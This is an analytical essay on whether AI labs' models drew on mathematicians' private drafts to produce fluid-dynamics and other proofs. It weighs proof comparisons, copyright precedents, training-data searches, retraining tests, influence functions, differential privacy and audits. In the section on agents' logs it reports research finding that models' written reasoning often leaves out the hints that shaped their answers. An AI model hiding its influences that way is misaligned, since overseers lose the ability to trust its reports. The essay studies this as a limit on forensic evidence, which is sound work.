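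The CyberSec Guru quotes Thom as writing that OpenAI's command of the less favoured Kun–Thom approach "made me wonder how the model found this route". The calculation for the neglected approach applies here. Mathematicians expected a proof to come from quantum games, but OpenAI's agents may have tried that approach too and failed.

The Kun–Thom theorems were already in print, so the new matching step would be a better test than the choice of approach. If Thom and his colleague kept their ChatGPT conversations, they can compare them with the published proof without OpenAI's help. An intermediate lemma that appeared in both but nowhere in the literature would be far stronger evidence than the use of expanders in both.

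### Comparing the fluid proofs

OpenAI's defence is that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's. This is true of the papers both sides published in September, but the most specific resemblance came to light later and concerns a proof the pair have not released.

In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the singularity comes from a single shrinking vortex. If $\tau$ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex core's radius shrinks like $\tau^{1/2}$ and its height like $\tau^{1/2-h}$, where $h$ is a fixed number below 1/100. Its speed grows like $\tau^{-1/2-h}$, but the core shrinks fast enough that its energy tends to zero. The difficulty is the ring where the core meets the calmer fluid outside, because holding the flow together there would take an infinite force. The proof fills the ring with brief oscillating pulses, whose combined push cancels the infinite part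 and leaves a smooth force.

In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade, the singularity comes from the layers of oscillation, each of which amplifies a finer one, whereas the pulses in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof only repair the force.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have studied that proof more closely than most. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), they rewrote its first half for other mathematicians and disclaimed any original contribution. They mention a cascade result by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng among related works but don't present it as the source of the construction. In a later paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), they credit OpenAI with two ideas that they reuse: keeping five integrals fixed so that part of the vortex can change without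 disturbing the rest, and cancelling the unwanted stress with two families of pulses.

Lei and Ren explain the proof rather than investigate its origin, and they compare it only with public work. Still, their account fits poorly with Scientific American's report that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. The report is right only if "method" means combining a smooth force with ever finer oscillations.

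For the Euler equations, the comparison runs in the opposite direction. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's model had used totally different means, and the pair's public proof is indeed different. In that proof, the outside force helps turn each wave so that the next one can grow. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* has no force, so the waves have to turn by themselves. It uses a kind of wave that the fluid dynamicists Alex Craik and William Criminale had described decades earlier:

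$$u = Dx+\mathbf{a}\,F(k\cdot x),\qquad \mathbf{a}\cdot k=0.$$

Here $Dx$ is a simple background flow, $F$ is a repeating profile, $k$ gives the wave's direction and fineness, and $\mathbf{a}$ gives the direction and strength of its motion. Because $\mathbf{a}$ and $k$ are at right angles, the wave doesn't distort itself. The background changes it according to

$$k'=-D^{T}k,\qquad \mathbf{a}'=-D\mathbf{a}+\frac{2\,k\cdot D\mathbf{a}}{|k|^2}\,k.$$

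The first equation describes how the wave rotates and changes wavelength, and the second describes how it can grow. A strong wave produces shear, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The shear amplifies a finer wave and rotates it into position to amplify the next, and infinitely many of these steps fit into a finite time.

In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu published their own unforced proof in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), with a short section on provenance. They write that Alpöge and Buckmaster had completed a second, still unreleased proof of the forced result before OpenAI released its Euler paper. By their account, it uses the same Craik–Criminale mechanism as OpenAI's paper and the same two reduced equations for a wave's strength.

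This is the most specific resemblance in either dispute, but it was reported by one of the parties and concerns a document that outsiders can't read. The matching equations add little evidence beyond the matching mechanism, because they follow from the wave equations once the existing shear is much stronger than the rest of the flow. The mechanism also has published precursors. OpenAI cites Fabijonas and Holm, who proposed piling such waves on top of one another, and Le Dizès and Leblanc, who showed why the simple version of that plan usually fails. A model could have combined these papers with the published cascades.

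Another explanation involves no leak. If an OpenAI model originally suggested these waves to the pair, a newer model from the same company might suggest them again without having trained on any of their sessions. The transcripts would show whether the pair or the model proposed the idea.

Comparing the two published unforced proofs is a poor way to look for a leak. They share more than the waves. For example, both give each wave a profile that is steep at the centre and shallow elsewhere. But OpenAI's paper had been public for about two months when the pair's appeared, so it could have influenced the pair's. Alpöge and colleagues say that Anthropic's models wrote the first version of their unforced proof from the pair's own drafts.

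These findings weaken two of OpenAI's arguments. The first is that its Euler theorem is unforced while the pair's is forced. However, Buckmaster said on September 7, before OpenAI published, that the pair's unfinished Navier–Stokes work pointed towards an unforced Euler proof. Alpöge and colleagues add that much of the argument for removing the force came from that work. The second is that the Navier–Stokes proofs differ. But OpenAI gave its Euler proof to the agents it moved onto Navier–Stokes, so any leak behind the Euler proof could have contributed to the Navier–Stokes proof, even if the finished proof looked nothing like the pair's drafts.

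Differences in detail between a proof and a draft are weak evidence against a leak. Suppose 99% of independent proofs would differ significantly from the draft, and so would 70% of proofs that borrowed its main idea. Finding such differences would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which would lower a 20% probability of a leak to 15%.

### Marks that survive a rewrite

An acknowledged rewrite shows what copying can leave behind. OpenAI locates points in its shrinking vortex with these coordinates, where $t$ is time, $r$ is the distance from the axis and $z$ is height:

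$$1-t=q(1-\eta^2),\qquad z=q^{1/2-h}\eta,\qquad X=\frac{r^2}{2q}.$$

Lei and Ren use

$$1-t=\lambda^2(1-Z^2),\qquad z=\lambda^{1-\delta}Z,\qquad R=\frac{r^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

The two coordinate systems use different letters, but replacing $q$ with $\lambda^2$ and $h$ with $\delta/2$ turns one into the other. Another author could have chosen many other coordinates for the same vortex. If these coordinates had appeared in a private draft from August, before OpenAI's paper existed, they would have been much harder to explain than a shared interest in smooth forces.

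The best evidence of copying is a shared feature that the mathematics doesn't require. One example is the same mistake in both texts, since there are many ways to go wrong. Another is private notation, such as Richard Schwartz's own terms and letter labels, which some First Proof answers reused. A third is an unpublished lemma in the same odd form, especially if a more natural version would work just as well.

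Formal checking destroys some of this evidence. Lean rejects any proof with a false step, so an error carried over from the source must be removed before the proof can pass. Rewriting for publication then removes odd notation. Harmless clutter may survive, such as an assumption the proof never uses or a constant of 320 where 10 would do.

Several such marks together can be strong evidence, but only if the investigator also counts the features that don't match. Suppose that each arbitrary choice in a proof would match the draft 50% of the time after copying and 5% of the time by chance. One match has a likelihood ratio of 10, and three have a ratio of 1,000, which would raise a 5% probability of a leak to 98%. If the investigator checked ten choices and the other seven didn't match, each mismatch would multiply the odds by $0.50/0.95$, reducing the overall ratio to about 11 and the probability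 to 37%. Someone who compared two 100-page proofs and reported only the matches could make almost any pair look suspicious.

Chance matches are also more common between texts written by language models. Two related models may both tend to use the same letter for a small parameter or the same cutoff function. To estimate the 5% fairly, one could have similar models write many proofs of related theorems and count how often their choices match.

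### Access and similarity in copyright law

Courts in the United States have long had to decide, without a witness, whether one songwriter copied another. A plaintiff can make a circumstantial case by showing that the defendant had access to the song and that the two songs are similar in ways that suggest copying. The defendant can answer that they wrote their song independently, which is a complete defence even if the songs are identical.

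Proving access takes more than showing that a company received the work. In *Jorgensen v. Epic/Sony Records* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a songwriter who had sent tapes to record companies also needed evidence linking the people who received them with those who created the disputed song. Buckmaster is in a similar position. His Codex sessions certainly reached OpenAI's servers, but he lacks evidence that they went from there into the model's training data.

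A lab's staff may sincerely believe that their model worked alone and still be mistaken, just as a songwriter can copy a melody without knowing it. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

The parallel fails when it comes to credit. Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a telephone company's directory, including four fictitious entries the company had planted. The copying was plain, but the telephone company still lost because the Supreme Court held that names and numbers in alphabetical order weren't original enough to protect. A mathematician's route to a proof is also an idea. If a model learned that route and wrote a proof in new words, the proof might not infringe copyright, even if the training did. Mathematicians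 would still say that the model's maker owed the source credit.

### What each date rules out

If OpenAI needs at least ten days to get a conversation into a model, the checkpoint that began work on September 1 could have reflected the pair's Euler breakthrough of August 15. If it needs at least three weeks, even a checkpoint saved on September 4 could not have reflected any conversation after August 14. Whether the pair's most valuable sessions could have influenced the model therefore depends on this delay, which OpenAI could measure from its own records.

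The same reasoning applies to the unreleased proof with the Craik–Criminale waves. The pair say they completed it before OpenAI released its paper on September 8, but OpenAI's agents had their Euler proof by September 5 at the latest, and probably a day or two earlier. If the pair first wrote down the mechanism in September, OpenAI's model is very unlikely to have learned it through training, and the resemblance is a coincidence or has a common source. If the mechanism was already in a Codex session in mid-August, a leak is possible. Dated files from the pair would narrow this down.

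In a September 8 post reproduced by *The Navier-Stokes Week*, Buckmaster (2026) questioned OpenAI's statement that it had been training its new model since August 28. August 28 was 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, but the timing could be a coincidence. If a lab started a new round of training once a month, there would be a better than 40% chance that one began in the 13 days after any given date.

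OpenAI started work right after hearing the rumour. It would have started on the same day whether or not its model had also trained on the pair's drafts, so the start date isn't evidence either way.

A success by an earlier model would be much more informative. If OpenAI gave the Euler problem, with no hints, to a model whose training data ended on July 31 and got the same proof, that would show that a model could find it without anything the pair wrote in August. It would not rule out help from the pair's earlier sessions or from anything the model could look up during the run. A failure would mean little, because the earlier model would also be less capable. In Thom's case, the model would have to predate the months in which he and his colleague discussed the matching problem.

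### When two groups find the same thing

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described a study of 264 such cases, which he called multiples. Two people or groups had made the discovery in 179 of them and three in 51. Merton argued that multiples are the normal pattern in science, and that many apparently solitary discoveries would have become multiples if news of the discovery hadn't stopped other scientists working towards it.

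His list can't supply a base rate for these disputes because it leaves out discoveries made only once. Many of the repeated discoveries it includes were also made years apart, while the gap to be explained here is days or weeks.

Short gaps become common when something makes a problem solvable for everyone at about the same time. Suppose two labs will each solve a problem on a random day within a period of $W$ days. The chance that they do so within 10 days of each other is

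$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{W}\right)^2.$$

The chance of such a coincidence is about 0.5% over ten years. If a new generation of models brings the problem within reach and both labs solve it in the following 60 days, the chance is about 31%. Such a coincidence may therefore be fairly ordinary now, though it would have been remarkable before 2025.

In another example from the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two co-authors announced a singularity for the unforced Euler equations within three hours of the pair's release, according to eChai. They had used a neural network with the equations built into its training, and Tao noted that a rigorous proof of stability was still missing. But Anandkumar mentioned in her post that she had just seen Buckmaster's announcement. Researchers hurry to publish when a rival does, so announcements cluster more tightly than the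 discoveries behind them, and what matters is when each group first had the idea.

Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, but the public dates don't establish whether either lab knew of the other's progress. Anthropic says that its model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, and OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. If the October 16 date is right, Anthropic's model can't have taken the algorithm from OpenAI's publication. A rumour might still have led someone to give the model the problem, because "without human input" describes only how the model worked. To test whether Anthropic's progress influenced OpenAI, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI's model found its own algorithm.

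Independent discovery looks plausible there, since both labs had very strong models and the hypothesis was an obvious target. This argument is weaker for Navier–Stokes because the forced cascade was a less obvious target.

*On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) reports that Claude, guided by Alpöge and Buckmaster, has since proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no force, in a proof checked in Lean. Lei and Ren classify it as a different kind of singularity. The fluid's speed grows at the rate that the equations' scaling suggests, whereas in OpenAI's solution it grows slightly faster. Alpöge and Buckmaster therefore didn't get the result by simply deleting the force from OpenAI's proof. Claude's result makes it easier to believe that OpenAI's model succeeded independently, though two experts were guiding Claude and OpenAI's proof was already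 public.

### What the agents' logs can show

If OpenAI kept its agents' messages, an investigator could search them for the first appearance of each key idea and see what came just before it. The Craik–Criminale waves might appear after an agent opened a paper on them, after dozens of failed attempts with other waves, or in a prompt that a person had written. The investigator would need only the prompts to test Bryan's claim that OpenAI steered its agents with a rumoured strategy.

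An investigator could also use the logs to count how many groups proposed the same idea without hearing it from one another, and to check whether the idea appeared before or after OpenAI changed checkpoints. If the first checkpoint had already produced the idea, data added between the two checkpoints wasn't needed to produce it. An idea that appeared only after the change could have come from new data or from the second checkpoint being more capable.

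A log is much less helpful when an idea appears in it without explanation. An agent might write "try a Craik–Criminale wave here" because it had trained on the original paper, a textbook, a private draft or all three, and the model has no record of which text was responsible. The steps that follow show how the agent developed the idea, but they can be complete and correct without revealing why the agent thought of it.

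A model's written reasoning can also omit influences that are in its prompt. In a 2025 experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those models are old. An influence from training is probably harder for a model to report than a hint in the prompt, which it can at least point to.

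Suppose that if the agents had used a leaked draft, there was a 25% chance they would mention it in their reasoning. Finding no mention would then lower a 20% probability of a leak only to about 16%. But if an agent attributed a lemma to an unpublished manuscript, or called the lemma by a name that existed only in the pair's Codex sessions, that one message could outweigh everything else in the log.

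## What the developer's records, retraining and outside audits can prove

Only OpenAI can search that log, and it also holds the training data, the account settings and the saved checkpoints. An outsider who wants better evidence than a comparison of proofs therefore has to get it from OpenAI. That evidence could range from an employee's word, which takes no effort to give, to an experiment in which the company retrains the model without the disputed drafts.

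### Denials and account checks

A company's denial of a leak is strong evidence only if the company checked carefully. If a company denies every leak that didn't happen and also 90% of the real ones, because its staff haven't noticed them, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers a 20% probability of a leak only to about 18%. Sellke's one-line answer to Thom didn't describe any check, so Thom had little reason to give it much more weight than that. Willison once asked someone at OpenAI how the company stops a model from giving one user's secret access key to another. The employee replied that OpenAI takes great pains to prevent this but wouldn't say how.

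A denial with a stated scope is more useful, because someone could later show that it was false. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that, according to an investigation, the pair's Codex prompts from the previous two months "could not have influenced the system". Smithsonian Magazine had described the finding as covering only one of the two men. OpenAI has not published the materials behind the finding, and its wording could mean several things. The account may have had training switched off, or the prompts may have been too recent to enter any training set. Either would be strong evidence. Someone may instead have searched the data and found nothing, in which case the strength of the evidence depends on how good the search was.

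The easiest real evidence to get is an account check, which might take a day. An employee lists the training setting on each day, every thumbs-up, every shared link, and every time a person or program opened the conversations. If training was off throughout and the user never sent feedback, the conversations could not have entered the training data by the ordinary route. If the access log has no unexplained entries, probably no one went looking for the draft. The CyberSec Guru notes that copyright suits against AI companies have already shown that retention schedules and deletions can be traced, so such records are not unusual.

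The check would probably be inconclusive for Thom. His conversations from before June 29 may have been eligible for training, but that doesn't show whether anyone selected them.

Because Thom works in Dresden, he can start with a free request under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data and the purposes it is used for. Article 11 largely exempts a company that can no longer tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies information that identifies it. For Thom, that might be a distinctive lemma.

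### Searching the training data

A search of the training data needs data lineage, the record of which data went into which checkpoint and when. Without it, the search may cover the wrong files. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the model behind the non-sofic proof as an internal version of Astra, so a search of the released model's data could miss the relevant material. The search should also cover the training data of older models whose output helped train the newer one.

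A program can easily find an exact phrase, even in an enormous collection. It first builds an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. It then looks up the phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, repeatedly halving the range left to search. For 10 trillion positions, that takes about 44 steps.

*OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a tool that compares the answers of the institute's OLMo models with their training data, which is public. Within seconds, the tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in several trillion tokens of training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays the documents that contain them. If an OLMo model had written the non-sofic proof, Thom could have checked its sentences against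 the training data himself in an afternoon.

The tool's makers warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned the phrase elsewhere or composed it itself. The absence of a match is also weak evidence, because a reworded draft leaves no long stretch of identical text. OpenAI can't simply publish its training data as the institute does, because any users' conversations in it would expose drafts that their authors want to protect, but it could run the same kind of tool internally.

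To find reworded copies of the draft, a developer can search by meaning. A program converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The developer then looks for the passages closest to the draft's key lemma. In a large dataset, this method produces many false matches. Ten trillion tokens make 20 billion passages of 500 tokens each. If one unrelated passage in a million is similar enough to be flagged, someone has to read 20,000 false matches, which takes nearly 1,700 hours at five minutes each. At that rate, a post-training set of one billion tokens would give about two. It therefore makes sense to start with the post-training data and the user data from the months in question, which is also where a private draft is most likely to be.

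The searchers should take a test before looking for the draft, because a failed search means little unless we know how often they find text that is in the data. Somebody gives them ten reworded passages whose originals are known to be in the data, and counts how many originals they find. If they find nine, a failure to find the draft lowers a 20% probability of a leak to about 2%. If they find three, the probability falls only to about 15%.

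A search of the training data can also help the developer. If it turned up the new matching step of the non-sofic proof in an obscure paper from the 1990s, that would explain the step without any leak. But finding a private draft would show only that the draft was in the training data, and the developer could still argue that the model would have found the proof without it.

### Removing the data and running the problem again

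The developer can test that argument directly by retraining from the last checkpoint it saved before the suspect data came in, this time without that data. It then gives the new model the same problem many times, with the same tools and amount of computing. It also has to rerun the original model, because one success doesn't show how often that model succeeds.

If $p_1$ is the original model's success rate and $p_0$ the retrained model's, the number of runs that each model needs is roughly

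$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a 30% success rate from a 10% one, the developer needs

$$n \approx 7.84\times\frac{0.21+0.09}{0.04}\approx 59$$

runs of each model, or 118 in total. Telling 30% from 25% would take about 1,250 runs of each. If the original model succeeded in 18 of 60 runs and the retrained one in six, the best estimate would be that two-thirds of the successes depended on the removed data. If the retrained model never succeeded in 60 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 5%.

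For Navier–Stokes, 118 runs at $5 million each would cost $590 million, which is absurdly expensive. The runs would cost much less for the non-sofic group. OpenAI said the tokens needed for its August solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison took to mean $2,000 per solution. Even if he is right, 118 runs of similar length would cost less than $240,000. Unsuccessful runs could go on for longer, so the developer would have to cap them. The retraining might cost far more than the runs, particularly if Thom's conversations had entered an older model and the developer had to rebuild every model since.

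OpenAI could also test the Euler half of the Navier–Stokes dispute. Its Euler proof took a small fraction of the later effort, and it is the one that resembles the pair's unreleased manuscript. The company could retrain the model without the pair's sessions, rerun the Euler problem and count how often the agents choose the Craik–Criminale waves. If they often chose them anyway, that would be good evidence for independent discovery.

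Running each model more times can't remove the effect of chance in training. Suppose that models trained on identical data in different random orders have success rates with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The difference between two such models then has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a 20-point gap could be due to chance. Comparing the averages of four models of each kind reduces that standard deviation to under 6 points. The developer therefore needs several retrainings as well as many runs.

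The experiment can also fail if the developer doesn't remove every trace of the solution. A summary of the draft may stay in the training data, or the agents may search a copy of the web that includes the published solution. Anyone who guided the agents now, as OpenAI's staff did the first time, could also leak hints, because they would know which ideas work. A fair rerun would reuse the original opening prompts and leave the later guidance to a program with fixed instructions.

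Some researchers try to make an existing model "unlearn" a text by training it further, which takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. It is a poor substitute here, because the model may stop reproducing the text but retain the useful idea.

### Influence functions as a cheaper estimate

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining by calculation. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Instead of deleting a document, one works out how the parameters would shift if the document had counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change the probability of the disputed text. If training used $n$ documents, removing document $z$ changes the loss on an output $y$ by about

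$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The gradients $\nabla L(y)$ and $\nabla L(z)$ are the directions in parameter space that raise the loss on each text fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. For a large model, $H$ is far too big to write out in full, so researchers approximate it. A positive result means that the output would be less probable without the document.

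In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential documents tended to share a theme with the output more than its wording, which is encouraging for anyone trying to trace an idea. But the estimated influence almost disappeared when a document mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order, so a draft that put the conclusion before the method might get a score near zero.

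Tests of reliability have had mixed results. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining a small image network and found a correlation of 0.86. For language models, Zhe Li and colleagues reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. Ilyas and Engstrom write in *MAGIC* (2025) that estimates from earlier large-scale methods often correlate only weakly with the true effects. Their own method is much more accurate, but it works back through every step of one exactly repeatable training run, so the developer must have a full record of that run.

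An investigator could use influence scores to choose which documents to read and which to remove in a retraining test. It would be better to score the single message in which an agent first proposed the decisive idea than to score the whole proof. A long proof is mostly routine calculation, so its score would give little evidence of where the idea came from.

### Limiting one person's influence in advance

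A developer can also limit how much a model learns from any one user before a dispute arises. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. A training method $M$ satisfies it at the user level if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one user's data, and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

One user's data can therefore raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a tiny $\delta$. The developer achieves this by limiting how much each user's text can change the parameters in a training step, then adding enough random noise to hide a change of that size.

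The guarantee puts a limit on dependence. Ignoring $\delta$, the share of successes that depend on one user's draft can be no more than

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

That is less than 10% when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but 86% when $\varepsilon = 2$, which is probably too high to reassure most mathematicians. If the model would find a proof 3% of the time without the draft, the draft could raise this to 3.3% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 22% with $\varepsilon = 2$. The limit applies to the whole effort's chance of success, even with 10,000 agents, provided that neither the agents nor the staff can read the draft while they work.

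Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, is the best-known language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee has $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$, but it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a user may have written many sequences. An 8,000-token draft fills about eight. For $k$ sequences, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With eight sequences and $\varepsilon = 2$, that is $e^{16}$, or almost nine million, so the guarantee puts no practical limit on what the model could learn from the whole draft.

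User-level protection would solve that problem, but it wouldn't cover an idea that several people share. Thom and his colleague have separate accounts. If each has protection at $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor for both together is $e^4$, or about 55. If five members of a seminar discuss the same trick with a chatbot, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn what many people's data have in common, and a research idea that a handful of colleagues have typed in can start to look like common knowledge.

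The noise also makes models worse. Google estimated that privately trained models performed comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. A developer could reduce this effect by adding noise only in the stages that use conversations, which are a small part of training.

### Dated commitments and proofs of training

In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv", which rearranges into *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". This let him show later that he had known the law by that date, without revealing it to his rivals when he published the anagram.

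A cryptographic hash does the same job for a file of any length. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 256 bits, and changing one comma produces an unrelated string. To commit to a file $m$, its owner picks a random number $r$ and publishes

$$c = \mathrm{SHA256}(m\,\|\,r),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two together. Later the owner reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute $c$. The random number stops others from testing guesses, which would be easy if $m$ were only "the conjecture is false". The cost is practically zero.

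If Buckmaster and Alpöge published such a string whenever they finished a proof, they could later show what they had and when, including for the unreleased Euler proof. A lab could do the same for its prompts before a run, and for the list of its training data on the day it saves each checkpoint.

A commitment shows that somebody possessed a file by a certain date, but not that they wrote it or found the result independently, since a lab could copy a draft one day and hash it the next. Someone could also commit to a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that came true, so the number of commitments a person has made matters. A hash labelled "Navier–Stokes" would itself start a rumour, so publishing it without a title is safer.

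A developer can reduce a long list of documents to a single string by hashing the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs. Showing that a given document is on a list of 10 billion takes about 34 hashes. If the list is sorted, the developer can also show that a document is not on it by revealing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. Both checks work only for exact copies, and neither shows whether the developer left files off the list.

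Proofs of training data are meant to close that gap by tying the list to the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed such a scheme in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits to its data, code and checkpoints. A verifier then reruns some segments of the training and checks that each leads from one saved checkpoint to the next. Rerunning only a sample takes less computation but can easily miss rare use of hidden data. If one of 1,000 segments used hidden conversations and the verifier reran 20 at random, the chance of picking that segment would be 2%. The reruns also never match perfectly, because hardware introduces small differences, and the effect of a single draft might be too small to distinguish from them.

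In principle, a developer could keep its data hidden from a verifier by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. Large language models have many thousands of times as many parameters and train for a huge number of steps, so at that speed the method is impractical for them. Even a perfect proof would establish only which files the developer used, and somebody would still have to search those files for the idea.

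### An audit that keeps conversations private

Outsiders have already won the right in court to search users' conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected to orders that it produce ChatGPT logs in the copyright litigation against it, but lost, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*. The news organisations may search 20 million de-identified conversations but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant to the case.

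A sample like that would be nearly useless to Thom. Even if each ChatGPT user had only one conversation a week, 20 million conversations would be under 0.1% of a year's total, and without names nobody could look for his. An audit of one person's draft raises fewer privacy problems, because the author can consent to the search and the auditors need to see a stranger's conversation only when it appears to match.

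Such an audit could divide the work as follows.

| Who | What they see | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematician | Their own conversations and drafts | A hash of a list of the draft's key ideas |
| Technical auditors, on the company's machines | Data lineage, settings, access logs and search results | Which checkpoints and data sets they covered, and their score on the search test |
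| Two mathematicians from the field, under a duty of confidence | The draft, the matching passages and the agents' log | Whether a match contains the idea, where the idea first appears in the log, and any public source for it |
| The company | The report before publication | Its reply, and a count of the passages it removed for privacy or security |

The mathematician should fix the list of ideas before anyone searches, so that nobody can adjust it to fit what the search finds. The auditors should also search for decoys, which are ideas from drafts that other mathematicians never typed into any AI tool. If three of 20 decoys produce a "match", then a match for the real draft is weak evidence. The two mathematicians should judge the passages without knowing which draft is the real one, although in a small field they may well guess.

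If the auditors find nothing, they should publish that result and the search's hit rate. If they find the idea in the training data and no public source for it, the company would have good reason to pay for a retraining test. The audit would probably take a few people several weeks, which is little work compared with the Navier–Stokes effort.

Outside evaluators could collect useful evidence even earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that the company promised this in September without naming a partner or terms of access. If an evaluator gave every checkpoint the same list of open problems and kept dated results, it could later identify which checkpoint first solved a disputed problem. The evaluator wouldn't need to see any user's data.

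### What mathematicians asked for

Thom's demands for the settings, data sets and checkpoints behind OpenAI's denial come closest to this kind of audit. The CyberSec Guru would also check the logs of what the model retrieved during the solving runs. From these records, an auditor could tell whether the conversations reached the model but not whether the model needed them, and Thom hasn't asked for a retraining test.

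On September 11, Tao (2026) published the best-known statement from mathematicians, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists object that companies use famous problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions without time for a proper write-up or citations, which "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They call on the companies to address these issues urgently but do not propose inspecting training data. Their main concern is that a flood of answers could displace human understanding, which even a perfect audit would not prevent.

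OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. He also acknowledges that the labs can ignore the group's advice.

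The group published its recommendations on September 29, after more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks a lab to publish:

- the model's name, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
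- how the lab came to use AI on that particular problem
- when it releases many results at once, how many problems of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve

Some of this would help in a dispute about a leak. A lab that explained how it came to work on a problem would have to mention any rumour that played a part, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes. The prompts would show whether its staff had passed on a strategy. But the recommendations for the initial release don't cover training data or users' conversations, so a lab could follow all of them and leave Thom's question unanswered. A summary of the reasoning could also omit the one relevant message.

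AGMAI instead asks labs to search the literature and cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if the model discovered it independently. Labs then don't need to find out where the model got a published idea in order to credit it. This rule would have covered Thom's 2019 paper with Kun. It doesn't help with an unpublished draft, because a literature search can't find one.

### What OpenAI released in October, and why labs withhold data

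On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI's August announcement had not included a figure of this kind, which is close to what the advisory group had requested. Hardly any of the 4,000 problems can have had a private solution in the training data, yet the model made progress on about 9% of them. This makes it easier to believe that the model could solve a hard problem without a leaked solution. But the 9% is an average, so it is weak evidence about any particular famous theorem, and it does not show whose conversations OpenAI trained on.

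The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request, which was to stop testing such problems on internal models. AHM (2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and those who also stop using its tools will no longer give it their drafts.

OpenAI's most prominent stated reason for withholding conversations is privacy. According to Ars Technica, the company vowed to do everything in its power to avoid sharing ordinary users' chats. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the chats but a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential search, since a court has already set terms under which outsiders can examine them.

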